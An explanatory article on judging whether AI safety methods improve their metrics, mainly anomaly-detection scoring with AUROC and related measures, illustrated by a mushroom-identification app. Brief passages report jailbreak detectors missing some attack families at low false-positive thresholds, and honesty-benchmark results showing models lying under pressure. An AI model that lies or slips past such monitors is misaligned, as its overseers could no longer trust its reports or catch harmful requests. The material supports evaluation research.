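# Measuring whether an AI safety method improves its safety metric

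## The safety goal, the metric and the gain

Much technical research on AI safety is about methods for training, filtering or monitoring an AI system so that it causes less harm. Researchers can rarely measure the reduction in harm directly, so they judge a method by comparing test scores for systems with and without it. A typical claim is "our method raises detection AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93". Detection here means noticing inputs unlike those a model learned from, and AUROC measures how well a detector does this. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In this example, given one unfamiliar input and one ordinary input, both picked at random, the detector ranks the unfamiliar one as stranger about 88 times in 100 without the method and about 93 times with it.

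The claim means "safer" only if the team computed both scores correctly, on unfamiliar inputs like those the system will receive in use, and the 0.88 comes from a fair baseline. Better ranking must also lead to less harm, which we can't establish from AUROC alone.

For example, a phone app might name wild mushrooms from photographs, using an image classifier trained on 500 species. An ordinary classifier must always pick one of those 500 names, so it gives a mushroom of any other species the name of a known one, perhaps an edible one. An anomaly detector works alongside the classifier and scores how unusual each photograph is. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the app withholds the name or passes the photograph to a person who knows mushrooms. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, describes both kinds of response, a cautious default and human review, in a co-written post on research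 problems in the field, and his examples include pictures of species that a model has never seen.

The safety goal is the outcome that the app's makers want, for example that the app never leads anyone to eat a poisonous mushroom by identifying it as an edible one. The safety metric is the number used as a proxy for this goal, here the detector's AUROC. The test data are the photographs on which the team computes the metric, some of known species and some of species absent from the model's training data. The baseline is the system that the team compares with the new one, either the same app without the new method or the app with the best simple alternative, such as treating low confidence in the top guess as a sign that the species is unknown.

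These parts can fail separately. For example, a team may compute AUROC correctly but use test photographs of cars and houses, which any detector can tell from mushrooms. The team would then learn almost nothing about how its detector handles the look-alike species that poison people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to settle why they are running an evaluation, then define precisely what they want to measure, and then justify the tasks and metrics by that definition. The guidance mostly concerns capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but this order seems at least as important for safety, where the thing to measure is usually harder to define.

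### What counts as a gain

A safety gain is the difference between the scores of two systems on the same safety metric and the same test data, when the systems differ only in the method. In the opening claim, the gain is 0.05. The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the mushroom team installed its new detector and, in the same month, replaced the classifier with a larger one. Measuring the new detector's contribution then requires running a third system, the larger classifier with the old detector. If that system reaches 0.92, the new detector contributed 0.01 of the gain and the larger classifier contributed the rest.

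Much of the research on anomaly detection avoids the problem. As Hendrycks notes, most of it takes a fixed model and looks for a better way to extract an anomaly score from it. The classifier is therefore the same on both sides of the comparison. Methods that retrain the model need more care because retraining can change many things at once.

Scoring has to stay the same too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same criteria and graders for every system they compare, so that a difference in scores reflects the outputs and not the grading. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because an evaluator who wants to know the best each model can do may need to prompt each one differently. But when the claim is about a single method, any other difference between the two systems could also explain the gain.

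The size of the gain depends on the choice of baseline. The new mushroom detector could be reported as having a gain of 0.43 over a detector that guesses, which would be accurate but useless. Evaluators also often call human performance on a test a "baseline". That kind of baseline helps them judge whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor, but it does not isolate what a method added.

*SURE* (2026) makes a claim of the same form. It describes a framework for fine-tuning language models (training finished models further) over three cycles to make their answers safer. Its metric is accuracy, adjusted so that long answers get no advantage, and its test data are about 1,600 items from Salad-bench, a safety benchmark for language models, and 5,500 from a Korean set of acceptable and unacceptable answers to ethical questions. The baseline is the model before the first cycle. Scores rose on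 all three models tested, with a maximum gain of 10.6%, which should not be read as the average. The team also had people rate 40 responses from the baseline and 40 from the fine-tuned model. In those ratings, the average safety score rose by up to 2.10 points and the "safety ratio" by 40%. The paper therefore reports at least three gains for one method, each on a different scale, and none of them is the amount by which the model became safer.

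### Inputs that someone has tampered with

An adversarial example, unlike the unknown mushroom, is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err. The change is often one that a person would hardly notice or would ignore. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs. A car that relied on such a system might fail to stop where a human driver normally would.

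A test for this weakness needs an attacker as well as a set of images. The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change the test allows. A model may do well when the attacker can shift each pixel slightly but fail when the attacker can put a sticker on the sign, and both results would be called robust accuracy. A figure for robust accuracy therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker may know and what resources the attacker may use.

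### Two measurements for one claim

A researcher who wants to show that a method improves safety should measure its effect on both its safety metric and general capabilities, meaning competence at ordinary tasks. The safety metric might be AUROC for an anomaly detector or robust accuracy for a defence against tampering. Researchers can't measure general capabilities directly, so they use scores that correlate with them, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) or the reward an agent collects in Atari video games.

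The second measurement is needed because a better result on the safety metric means better safety only if all else is equal, and often it isn't. Some methods raise both the safety metric and the system's general ability, and greater ability can help or hurt safety. In *Safetywashing*, a study of how safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents at random but could do more harm if someone misuses them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-5 writes far better, but a reviewer might judge it worse on safety because GPT-2 was unable to help anyone design a weapon.

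For the mushroom app, the second measurement is easy to make. If AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.93 while the classifier identifies known species exactly as well as before, the team has good evidence that the gain came from the detector. If the classifier has improved as well, some or all of the gain may have come from that improvement. A fall in ordinary accuracy matters too. Hendrycks reports that adversarial training, which trains a vision model on attacked images, sharply reduced accuracy on normal images, and a developer may well reject a method with that drawback.

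### Metrics in use

Researchers have settled on different metrics for different goals, and the safer direction is sometimes up and sometimes down.

| Safety goal | Metric | Safer direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection: notice unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Up |
| | FPR95: share of normal inputs flagged by mistake when the detector catches 95% of anomalies | Down |
| Adversarial robustness: withstand tampered inputs | Robust accuracy | Up |
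| Jailbreak resistance: refuse harmful requests despite trick prompts | Attack success rate: share of harmful goals for which an attack succeeds | Down |
| Calibration: state a confidence that matches results | RMS calibration error, Brier score | Down |
| Honesty: do not contradict one's own beliefs | Share of test cases without a lie, 1 − P(Lie) | Up |
| Removal of hazardous knowledge: lack what would help someone build a weapon | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such knowledge | Down, as far as chance |

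Benchmarks are harder to compare when a higher score means safer on some and less safe on others. Ren and colleagues therefore converted every score so that higher meant safer, replacing the share of successful attacks with the share of failed ones.

In the last row of the table, a score below about 25% is no improvement on 25%, because random guessing on questions with four options gets about that many right. A score of 5% would arguably be worse, since a model can hardly avoid the right answer so reliably without having information about which answer is right.

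The table lists two calibration metrics because researchers use both, and they measure different things. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence. Hendrycks compares a miscalibrated model to a chemical plant with faulty dials, where operators learn to ignore the dials and then miss a real warning. RMS calibration error measures the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. It also improves when the model gets more answers right, so a model with a better Brier score may be more accurate but just as overconfident as before. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error.

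Honesty is the most complicated goal to measure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. They separate this from accuracy, which is whether the belief is correct. To find the belief, they ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms. They also give it a prompt that creates a reason to state something false about the same fact. Another language model identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares the positions. Among ten models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

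This scheme does not count an answer as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score. In the published figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4% on 1 − P(Lie), though no model in the comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses the benchmark to test a technique that adjusts a model's internal signals. If a method raises the score, the gain could come from more honest answers or from more evasions, and readers need the separate counts to know which.

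### Questions for a measured gain

A safety score can be wrong even when its formula is correct, because the attack may have been too weak or the judge unreliable. Ren and colleagues checked their automated honesty scoring by labelling 150 examples by hand, and the two methods agreed on 86.4% of them. That is respectable, but they still disagreed on about one example in seven.

Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, point out that scores often vary with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the judge. If researchers do not document this variation, an apparent improvement is hard to tell from noise. A gain of 0.05 may be large or negligible, depending on how much the score varies when the safety method stays the same.

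The second measurement is necessary to tell whether the gain is due to safety or to the whole system becoming more capable, which would raise the safety metric along with everything else.

An improvement in the metric may not mean an equal improvement in the safety goal. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score, which measures how offensive or harmful a text is, falling from 0.48 to 0.23. Users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm, because the scale usually has no established link to what happens to them. The mushroom team also can't link its metric to harm until it finds out what people do when the app declines to name a mushroom, since some may eat it anyway.

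## Scoring an anomaly detector with AUROC

An anomaly detector gives each input a number called an anomaly score. A simple anomaly score, mentioned earlier, is higher when the classifier assigns a lower probability to its top guess. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The probabilities can be misleading if we read them as confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top guess had an average probability of 91%. But real digits usually got an even higher probability, so the score was still good at ranking noise as more anomalous than digits.

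At each threshold, the detector has a true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of anomalies it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of normal inputs it flags.

Suppose the mushroom team tests its detector on nine photographs. Five show species from the classifier's training data, with anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Four show species that weren't in the training data, with scores of 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. No threshold separates the two groups, because one photograph of a training species scored 0.6 and two photographs of new species scored lower.

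| Threshold | Unknown species flagged | TPR | Known species flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.32 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. With so few photographs, the curve is a staircase. Lowering the threshold past the score of an unknown mushroom moves the curve up by a quarter, and lowering it past the score of a known one moves the curve right by a fifth.

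AUROC is the area under this curve. Each move to the right adds a strip 0.2 wide and as tall as the TPR at that point. The five heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Pairing each of the four unknown mushrooms with each of the five known ones makes 20 pairs. The unknown mushroom with a score of 0.35 outscores three of the known ones, the one with 0.5 outscores four, and the other two outscore all five. So 17 of the 20 pairs are in the right order, or 0.85. The two calculations always agree because the height of each strip is the share of unknown mushrooms that outscore one of the known mushrooms. AUROC is therefore the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, with a tie counting as half.

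### Why AUROC became the standard

Hendrycks and Gimpel made AUROC one of their two metrics, and the field followed. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) examined how researchers score out-of-distribution detection (anomaly detection where the anomalies come from another data source) and found that every paper it examined used AUROC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard metric.

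AUROC scores a detector without requiring the researcher to choose a threshold. Reporting misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold is harder to do well, because the right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Someone developing a general method usually doesn't know that. Accuracy is a poor alternative when anomalies are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an unknown species, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

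AUROC also doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. TPR uses only the anomalies and FPR uses only the normal inputs, so if the mushroom team copied each of its five normal photographs ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.85. This matters because the proportion of anomalies in a test set often depends on which datasets happened to be available.

The chance level is 0.5 on every test, so all results share a baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered grades from "fail" at 50–60% to "excellent" at 90–100%, though they called this reading debatable and imprecise. A score above 0.5 can be misleading when anomalies differ from normal inputs in some irrelevant way. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, includes a check in which the agent's surroundings never change but the later part of each run is labelled "anomalous". One detector got an AUROC of 0.812 on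 this check, apparently because its scores drift upwards during a run. The benchmark therefore relies on comparisons between inputs from the same point in a run, on which the same detector averaged only 0.539.

Paplhám and colleagues explain that the best possible score for an input is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the input is among the anomalies divided by how probable it is among the normal inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, guarantees that this score has the highest TPR at every FPR. Nobody knows the two probabilities for real photographs, so every actual detector performs worse than the likelihood ratio would. One detector may fall short at low FPRs and another at high ones, so it matters which part of the ROC curve a metric measures.

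### FPR95, AUPR and TPR at a low FPR

To find FPR95 for the nine photographs, the team needs a threshold that catches at least 95% of the unknown mushrooms. There are only four, so the threshold must catch all of them, which puts it below 0.35. Two of the five known mushrooms score above that threshold, so FPR95 is 40%.

To report TPR at a fixed low FPR, the evaluator first chooses what share of normal inputs the detector may flag by mistake, often 5% or 1%, and then measures the share of anomalies it catches within that limit. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) calls the 5% version TPR5. The nine photographs are too few to measure it, because only five are normal and the FPR therefore moves in steps of 20%. At a 1% limit, even 100 normal inputs allow only one false alarm, so a usable figure needs far more of them.

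Some researchers average TPR over a range of low FPRs so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025), which studies machine sounds, reports a partial AUROC for FPRs up to 10%. This metric compares each anomaly only with the tenth of normal recordings that score highest. A cosmology competition, the *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), averages TPR over 100 FPRs from 0.1% to 5%, spaced so that the smallest ones count most. Its organisers chose that range because it matches the significance levels that scientists use.

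AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is another name for TPR. In the mushroom example, as the threshold falls, the detector catches the unknown species at precisions of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and then 4/6. Averaging these values, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.85, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. If the team copies each known photograph ten times, the last two precisions fall to 3/13 and 4/24, and AUPR falls to 0.60.

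AUPR thus depends on the share of anomalies in the test set, which is also its chance level. Two tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel both gave an AUROC of 95%, but their AUPRs were far apart. In the image test, about two thirds of the inputs were anomalies and AUPR was 97%. In the text test, which used movie reviews as normal inputs and product reviews as anomalies, about 11% were anomalies and AUPR was 60%. Someone who saw only the AUPR figures might think the detector had done much worse on text.

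### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC compresses a whole curve into one number, and different curves can have the same area. For example, suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that the scores of anomalies follow a bell curve with a higher mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between a random anomaly's score and a random normal input's score then has mean μ and variance 1 + σ², which gives

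AUROC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.95 requires the fraction in brackets to be 1.645. A "narrow" detector, whose anomaly scores have standard deviation 1, reaches it with μ = 2.33. A "wide" detector, whose anomaly scores have standard deviation 2, needs μ = 3.68.

| | Narrow detector | Wide detector |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of anomaly scores | mean 2.33, standard deviation 1 | mean 3.68, standard deviation 2 |
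| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | about 50% | about 75% |
| FPR95 | about 25% | about 35% |

Both detectors need a threshold of 2.33 to keep FPR at 1%, since 1% of normal scores lie above that value. The narrow detector catches half of its anomalies at this threshold, because their mean score is also 2.33. The wide detector catches three quarters, because the threshold is about 0.68 standard deviations below its mean anomaly score. To catch 95% of anomalies, each detector needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below its mean anomaly score. That threshold is 0.68 for the narrow detector, which then flags 25% of normal inputs, and 0.39 for the wide one, which flags 35%.

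So the wide detector is better by TPR at 1% FPR and the narrow one is better by FPR95. The wide detector gives many anomalies extreme scores, which makes them easy to catch, but it gives some others scores well within the normal range. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 16%, so the wide detector is the better choice if the highest tolerable FPR is below that, and the narrow one is better if it is above.

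Real detectors can switch rank in the same way. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks, or trick prompts, in a language model's internal signals. On Llama-3, a method called MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 over twelve kinds of jailbreak, compared with 0.938 for a simple linear classifier. With an FPR limit of 5%, MTK caught 74% of attacks and the linear classifier caught 68%. With a limit of 1%, MTK caught only 17% and the linear classifier caught 42%.

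Researchers also disagree about which group to call positive when computing FPR95. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in graph data, counts anomalies as positive, which is the definition used here. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal inputs as positive, so its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of anomalies the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. For the narrow detector, both definitions give about 25%. For the wide detector, one gives 35% and the other 15%, so which detector scores better depends on the definition. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in published work, along with some papers that don't say which they use. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same if a researcher swaps the two labels and reverses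 the sign of the scores.

### When anomalies are rare

An FPR of 5% sounds low, but it can mean that almost every alarm is false. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an anomaly and that a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are anomalies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, which is 4,995. Of its 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1.9%. As a formula, with π for the share of anomalies among all inputs,

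precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

On a test set with equal numbers of anomalies and normal inputs, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 95%. Its TPR, FPR and AUROC are the same in both settings. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, the detector would need an FPR below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real.

A reviewer who finds one real case in about 54 alarms will probably start to skim. Safety engineers call this alarm fatigue, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list it among the risks in how an organisation operates an AI system. They also expect better anomaly detectors to reduce it. Whether a higher AUROC reduces it depends on where the ROC curve has risen. A method that catches more anomalies only at FPRs above 20% won't help a team that can't handle that many false alarms.

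### The case against AUROC

AUROC gives every false positive rate (FPR) from 0 to 100% the same weight, including rates at which nobody would run the detector. A detector that catches nothing at FPRs below 5% and everything above that would still have an AUROC of 0.95, because FPRs below 5% make up only a twentieth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a case close to this extreme. Against a family of jailbreaks that append text to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 but caught only 11% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. With the same AUROC, it would have caught about 72% if the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly raised the share caught from 11% to 100%, while the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. This miss is fragile,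 since a small error in setting the threshold could remove it. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against the same family and caught 0.2% of the attacks, a result that Tehabsim and colleagues consider stable.

AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart normal and anomalous scores are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed imaginary detectors with perfect AUROC, some with a wide gap between the two groups of scores and some with almost none. When the gap is tiny, a threshold that is slightly off will either flag many normal inputs or miss many anomalies. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that in practice a team often has to choose its threshold from normal data alone, because it has no examples of the anomalies to come.

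A detector in use has a single threshold for every kind of anomaly, but benchmarks usually score each kind separately. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a method called ODIN on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. At a single threshold, ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and missed 4% of the anomalies from one dataset, 11% from another and 51% from a third, SVHN. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 89.9%, at the top of the "good" grade.

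The same paper proposes measuring separation with the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the FPR and the share of missed anomalies against the threshold. A lower AUTC means better separation. The scores for the nine mushroom photographs have an AUTC of about 0.35.

AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled, a serious drawback that the paper acknowledges. If the mushroom team divides every score and the threshold by ten, the app makes exactly the same decisions, yet its AUTC rises to about 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a random detector. The paper's results also give some reason for caution. On anomalies from TinyImageNet, a method called SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN, at 26% against 34%. But with the threshold set so that each method flags 5% of normal images, SNGP missed 14% of those anomalies and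 ODIN only 4%. It seems safer to treat AUTC as a warning that thresholds may be hard to set than as a way to rank detectors.

Setting the threshold is hard even with plenty of normal data. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds to give a 5% FPR on a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK's actual FPR was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. MTK seemed to catch 97% of attacks on average on Llama-2 with the curated threshold, but much of that came from flagging too many prompts of every kind. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, it caught 57%. AUROC can't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

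### The case for AUROC

The main defence of AUROC is that researchers often compare methods before anyone has decided how to use them. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that AUROC is the right metric in that situation because correcting any mistake raises it by the same amount. A mistake here is an anomaly that scores just below a normal input, with no other input between them. The mushroom detector makes two, with anomalies at 0.35 and 0.5 just below normal inputs at 0.4 and 0.6. Swapping the scores in either pair raises AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90. AUPR rises from 0.85 to 0.89 for the lower pair and to 0.92 for the higher one, so it gives more weight to getting the highest scores right. That makes sense for some uses, but a researcher with no particular use in mind has no reason to prefer it.

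McDermott and colleagues dispute the common belief that AUPR is the better metric whenever one class is rare. They found 424 publications that make this claim, of which 167 cite no source for it and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. *What Information Matters?* makes a version of the claim, warning that AUROC can be too optimistic when anomalies are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel also called AUROC "not ideal" when the two classes differ greatly in frequency, so they reported AUPR too.

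Both sides have a point. When anomalies are rare, a high AUROC does give a false impression of how useful the alarms will be, as the calculation with one anomaly in 1,000 shows. But to find the better of two methods, a metric mainly needs to put them in the right order, and rarity alone doesn't make AUPR better at that.

Some evidence suggests that detectors often keep their ranking when the metric changes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared the winners under FPR95 with the winners under AUGRC, which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds. In 83% of 48 comparisons, the AUGRC winner was also in the top group by FPR95. The FPR95 top groups were larger, averaging 4.1 methods against 2.5 for AUGRC, so switching to FPR95 mostly produced more ties. The study did not use AUROC on its own for this check, and FPR95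 gives little information about performance at very low FPRs, where MTK and the linear classifier swapped ranks.

The defence is weaker for safety work than for machine learning in general. If anomalies are rare and a person has to check each alarm, any realistic use will need a low FPR, even though the researcher may not know who will use the detector. Reporting TPR at 1% FPR alongside AUROC requires no extra experiments if the test includes enough normal inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend much the same, keeping AUROC as a secondary measure of ranking.

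### Matching the metric to the deployment

AUROC is a reasonable headline figure for a new method with no fixed use, but the researcher should also report the full ROC curve. If the new method's curve lies above the baseline's everywhere, users benefit whatever threshold they choose. If the curves cross, the researcher should report where they cross.

In the mushroom app, a miss could lead to someone being poisoned, while a false alarm only means that the app doesn't name a familiar mushroom. Its makers need a high TPR and want to know how many false alarms come with it, so FPR95 is more useful to them than TPR at 1% FPR. Even a 95% TPR may be too low, since the app would still give one in 20 unknown mushrooms the name of a known species. At a TPR of 99%, the narrow detector from the earlier example would flag 50% of normal inputs and the wide one about 84%. The narrow detector is clearly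 better for this app, but the app might not keep many users if it refuses to name half of all familiar mushrooms.

When people must review every alarm, their time limits how many false alarms the detector can raise. A team that receives 10,000 inputs a day and can check about 100 alarms has to keep the FPR near 1%. If ten of the 10,000 inputs are anomalies, the narrow detector finds about five and the wide one seven or eight. The right metrics here are TPR at 1% FPR and precision at the expected share of anomalies. TPR at 1% FPR also suits an automatic filter on users' prompts, since each false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

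AUPR suits a search where a team follows up only the highest-scoring cases and false leads are expensive. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. The test set needs a realistic share of positives, or the AUPR measured on it will not apply in real use. McDermott and colleagues advise against AUPR when a system must serve several groups fairly, because it can favour improvements for the group with more common positives. They also prefer AUROC for early cancer screening, where the threshold will be low and the important errors are among low-scoring cases.

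Before a detector goes into use, its developers should choose one threshold using normal inputs that resemble real traffic, then apply it unchanged to every kind of anomaly in the test. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress that the anomalies in the final test should not be used to choose the threshold. The developers can then report the observed FPR and a separate TPR for each kind of anomaly, since an average TPR can hide a kind that the detector almost always misses.

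## Choosing the anomalies for the test

An AUROC describes how a detector performs on one set of normal inputs and one set of anomalies. If the mushroom team swaps its unknown species for different ones, the AUROC will change even though the detector hasn't. The team wants the app to notice any unknown mushrooms people photograph in the future, but can only test it on unknown mushrooms the team already has pictures of.

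Nobody can draw a random sample of future anomalies, which would solve the problem, because there is no list to sample from. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) admit this about their own test set in *In or Out?*, where they chose varied and difficult classes. An average score on such a set depends on which anomalies its makers thought to include.

Formal definitions don't determine which anomalies to use either. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for anomaly detectors on images, defines a data source as out-of-distribution if almost all of its probability falls where normal data have practically none. For the mushroom app, photographs of cars and photographs of poisonous look-alikes both meet this definition.

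### Near and far anomalies

Researchers call anomalies "near" if they resemble the normal inputs and "far" if they don't. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other kinds of object as near anomalies, and digits, textures and scenery as far ones. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this, so they sorted its anomaly datasets by how badly detectors did on them. The near group for ImageNet is therefore harder by construction, and low scores on it aren't evidence that resemblance makes anomalies hard to detect. The small-image CIFAR benchmarks test that better, with mixed results. The simple baseline, which flags an input when the classifier has low confidence in its top guess, did worse on near anomalies than far ones for CIFAR-10 but slightly better on near ones for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories.

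The choice between near and far anomalies can determine whether a method improves on the baseline. The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 for the baseline and two methods, KNN and ASH. KNN measures how far an image's features (the numbers a classifier computes from it) are from those of the most similar training images. ASH simplifies the classifier's internal signals before computing a score.

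| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On ImageNet, KNN beats the baseline by 0.05 on far anomalies and loses to it by 0.05 on near ones. ASH beats the baseline there by about 0.10 on far anomalies and 0.02 on near ones, but on CIFAR-10 it is more than 0.12 worse on both. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results also use different classifiers, so the data may not fully explain why ASH helps on one and hurts on the other. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on four benchmarks and found none that was consistently best. Their figures date from 2023, and the project keeps a public leaderboard for newer methods.

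Detectors can miss far anomalies. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, which a camera fault could produce. With one classifier, a method called ViM accepted every black and every white image as normal, although it did well on photographs with other classifiers. A team that tested only on difficult photographs would have missed this failure.

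### New classes and new styles

Researchers call a change in class a semantic shift, as when the mushroom classifier is given a photograph of a species it wasn't trained on. A blurred photograph of a known species is a covariate shift, because the style is new but the class is familiar. The classifier can't name the new species correctly, but it may well name the blurred mushroom correctly, in which case an alarm would be a mistake.

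Most tests leave out unusual-looking images of known classes, such as a blurred mushroom. Zhang and colleagues added such images to the normal set in their ImageNet test and kept the anomalies the same. The added images were corrupted, differed in style or were collected differently. The AUROC of most methods on near anomalies fell by more than 10 percentage points, and that of the confidence baseline fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Many detectors evidently react to an unusual style as well as to an unknown class.

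The mushroom team's normal photographs should therefore include some that are blurred or badly lit.

### Normal images among the anomalies

Many test sets used with ImageNet contain images that are not anomalies. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common sets and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Anomaly test set | Share showing an ImageNet object |
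|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images came from categories that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others came from suitable categories but included an object from an ImageNet class, such as the zebras that often appear in the "striped" images in Textures.

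This contamination limits the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose that a share c of the supposed anomalies are really normal and get the same range of scores as other normal images. A perfect detector ranks every true anomaly above every normal image, but it can do no better than chance on the rest, so

AUROC = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2.

The limit is about 0.72 for Species and about 0.79 for SSB-hard. OpenOOD v1.5 averages SSB-hard with a clean dataset to get its near score for ImageNet. If its version of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, a perfect detector would score about 0.90 on the near group. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because a photograph with a familiar object half hidden in the background can still look unusual.

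Contamination also penalises better models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, a strong classifier confidently recognised some oranges in the background, and the test counted this as a missed anomaly. A weaker classifier guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting an anomaly. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a confidence baseline with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those typical of each class. When they removed the contaminated images from four datasets, the share of anomalies accepted as normal fell for both methods, and on each dataset it fell further for the Mahalanobis method. On the Species dataset, it fell by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis method and 25.6% for the baseline. So the contaminated images had hidden part of the Mahalanobis method's advantage.

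Researchers now have cleaner test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. The older sets are still in use, and OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO alongside SSB-hard and Textures.

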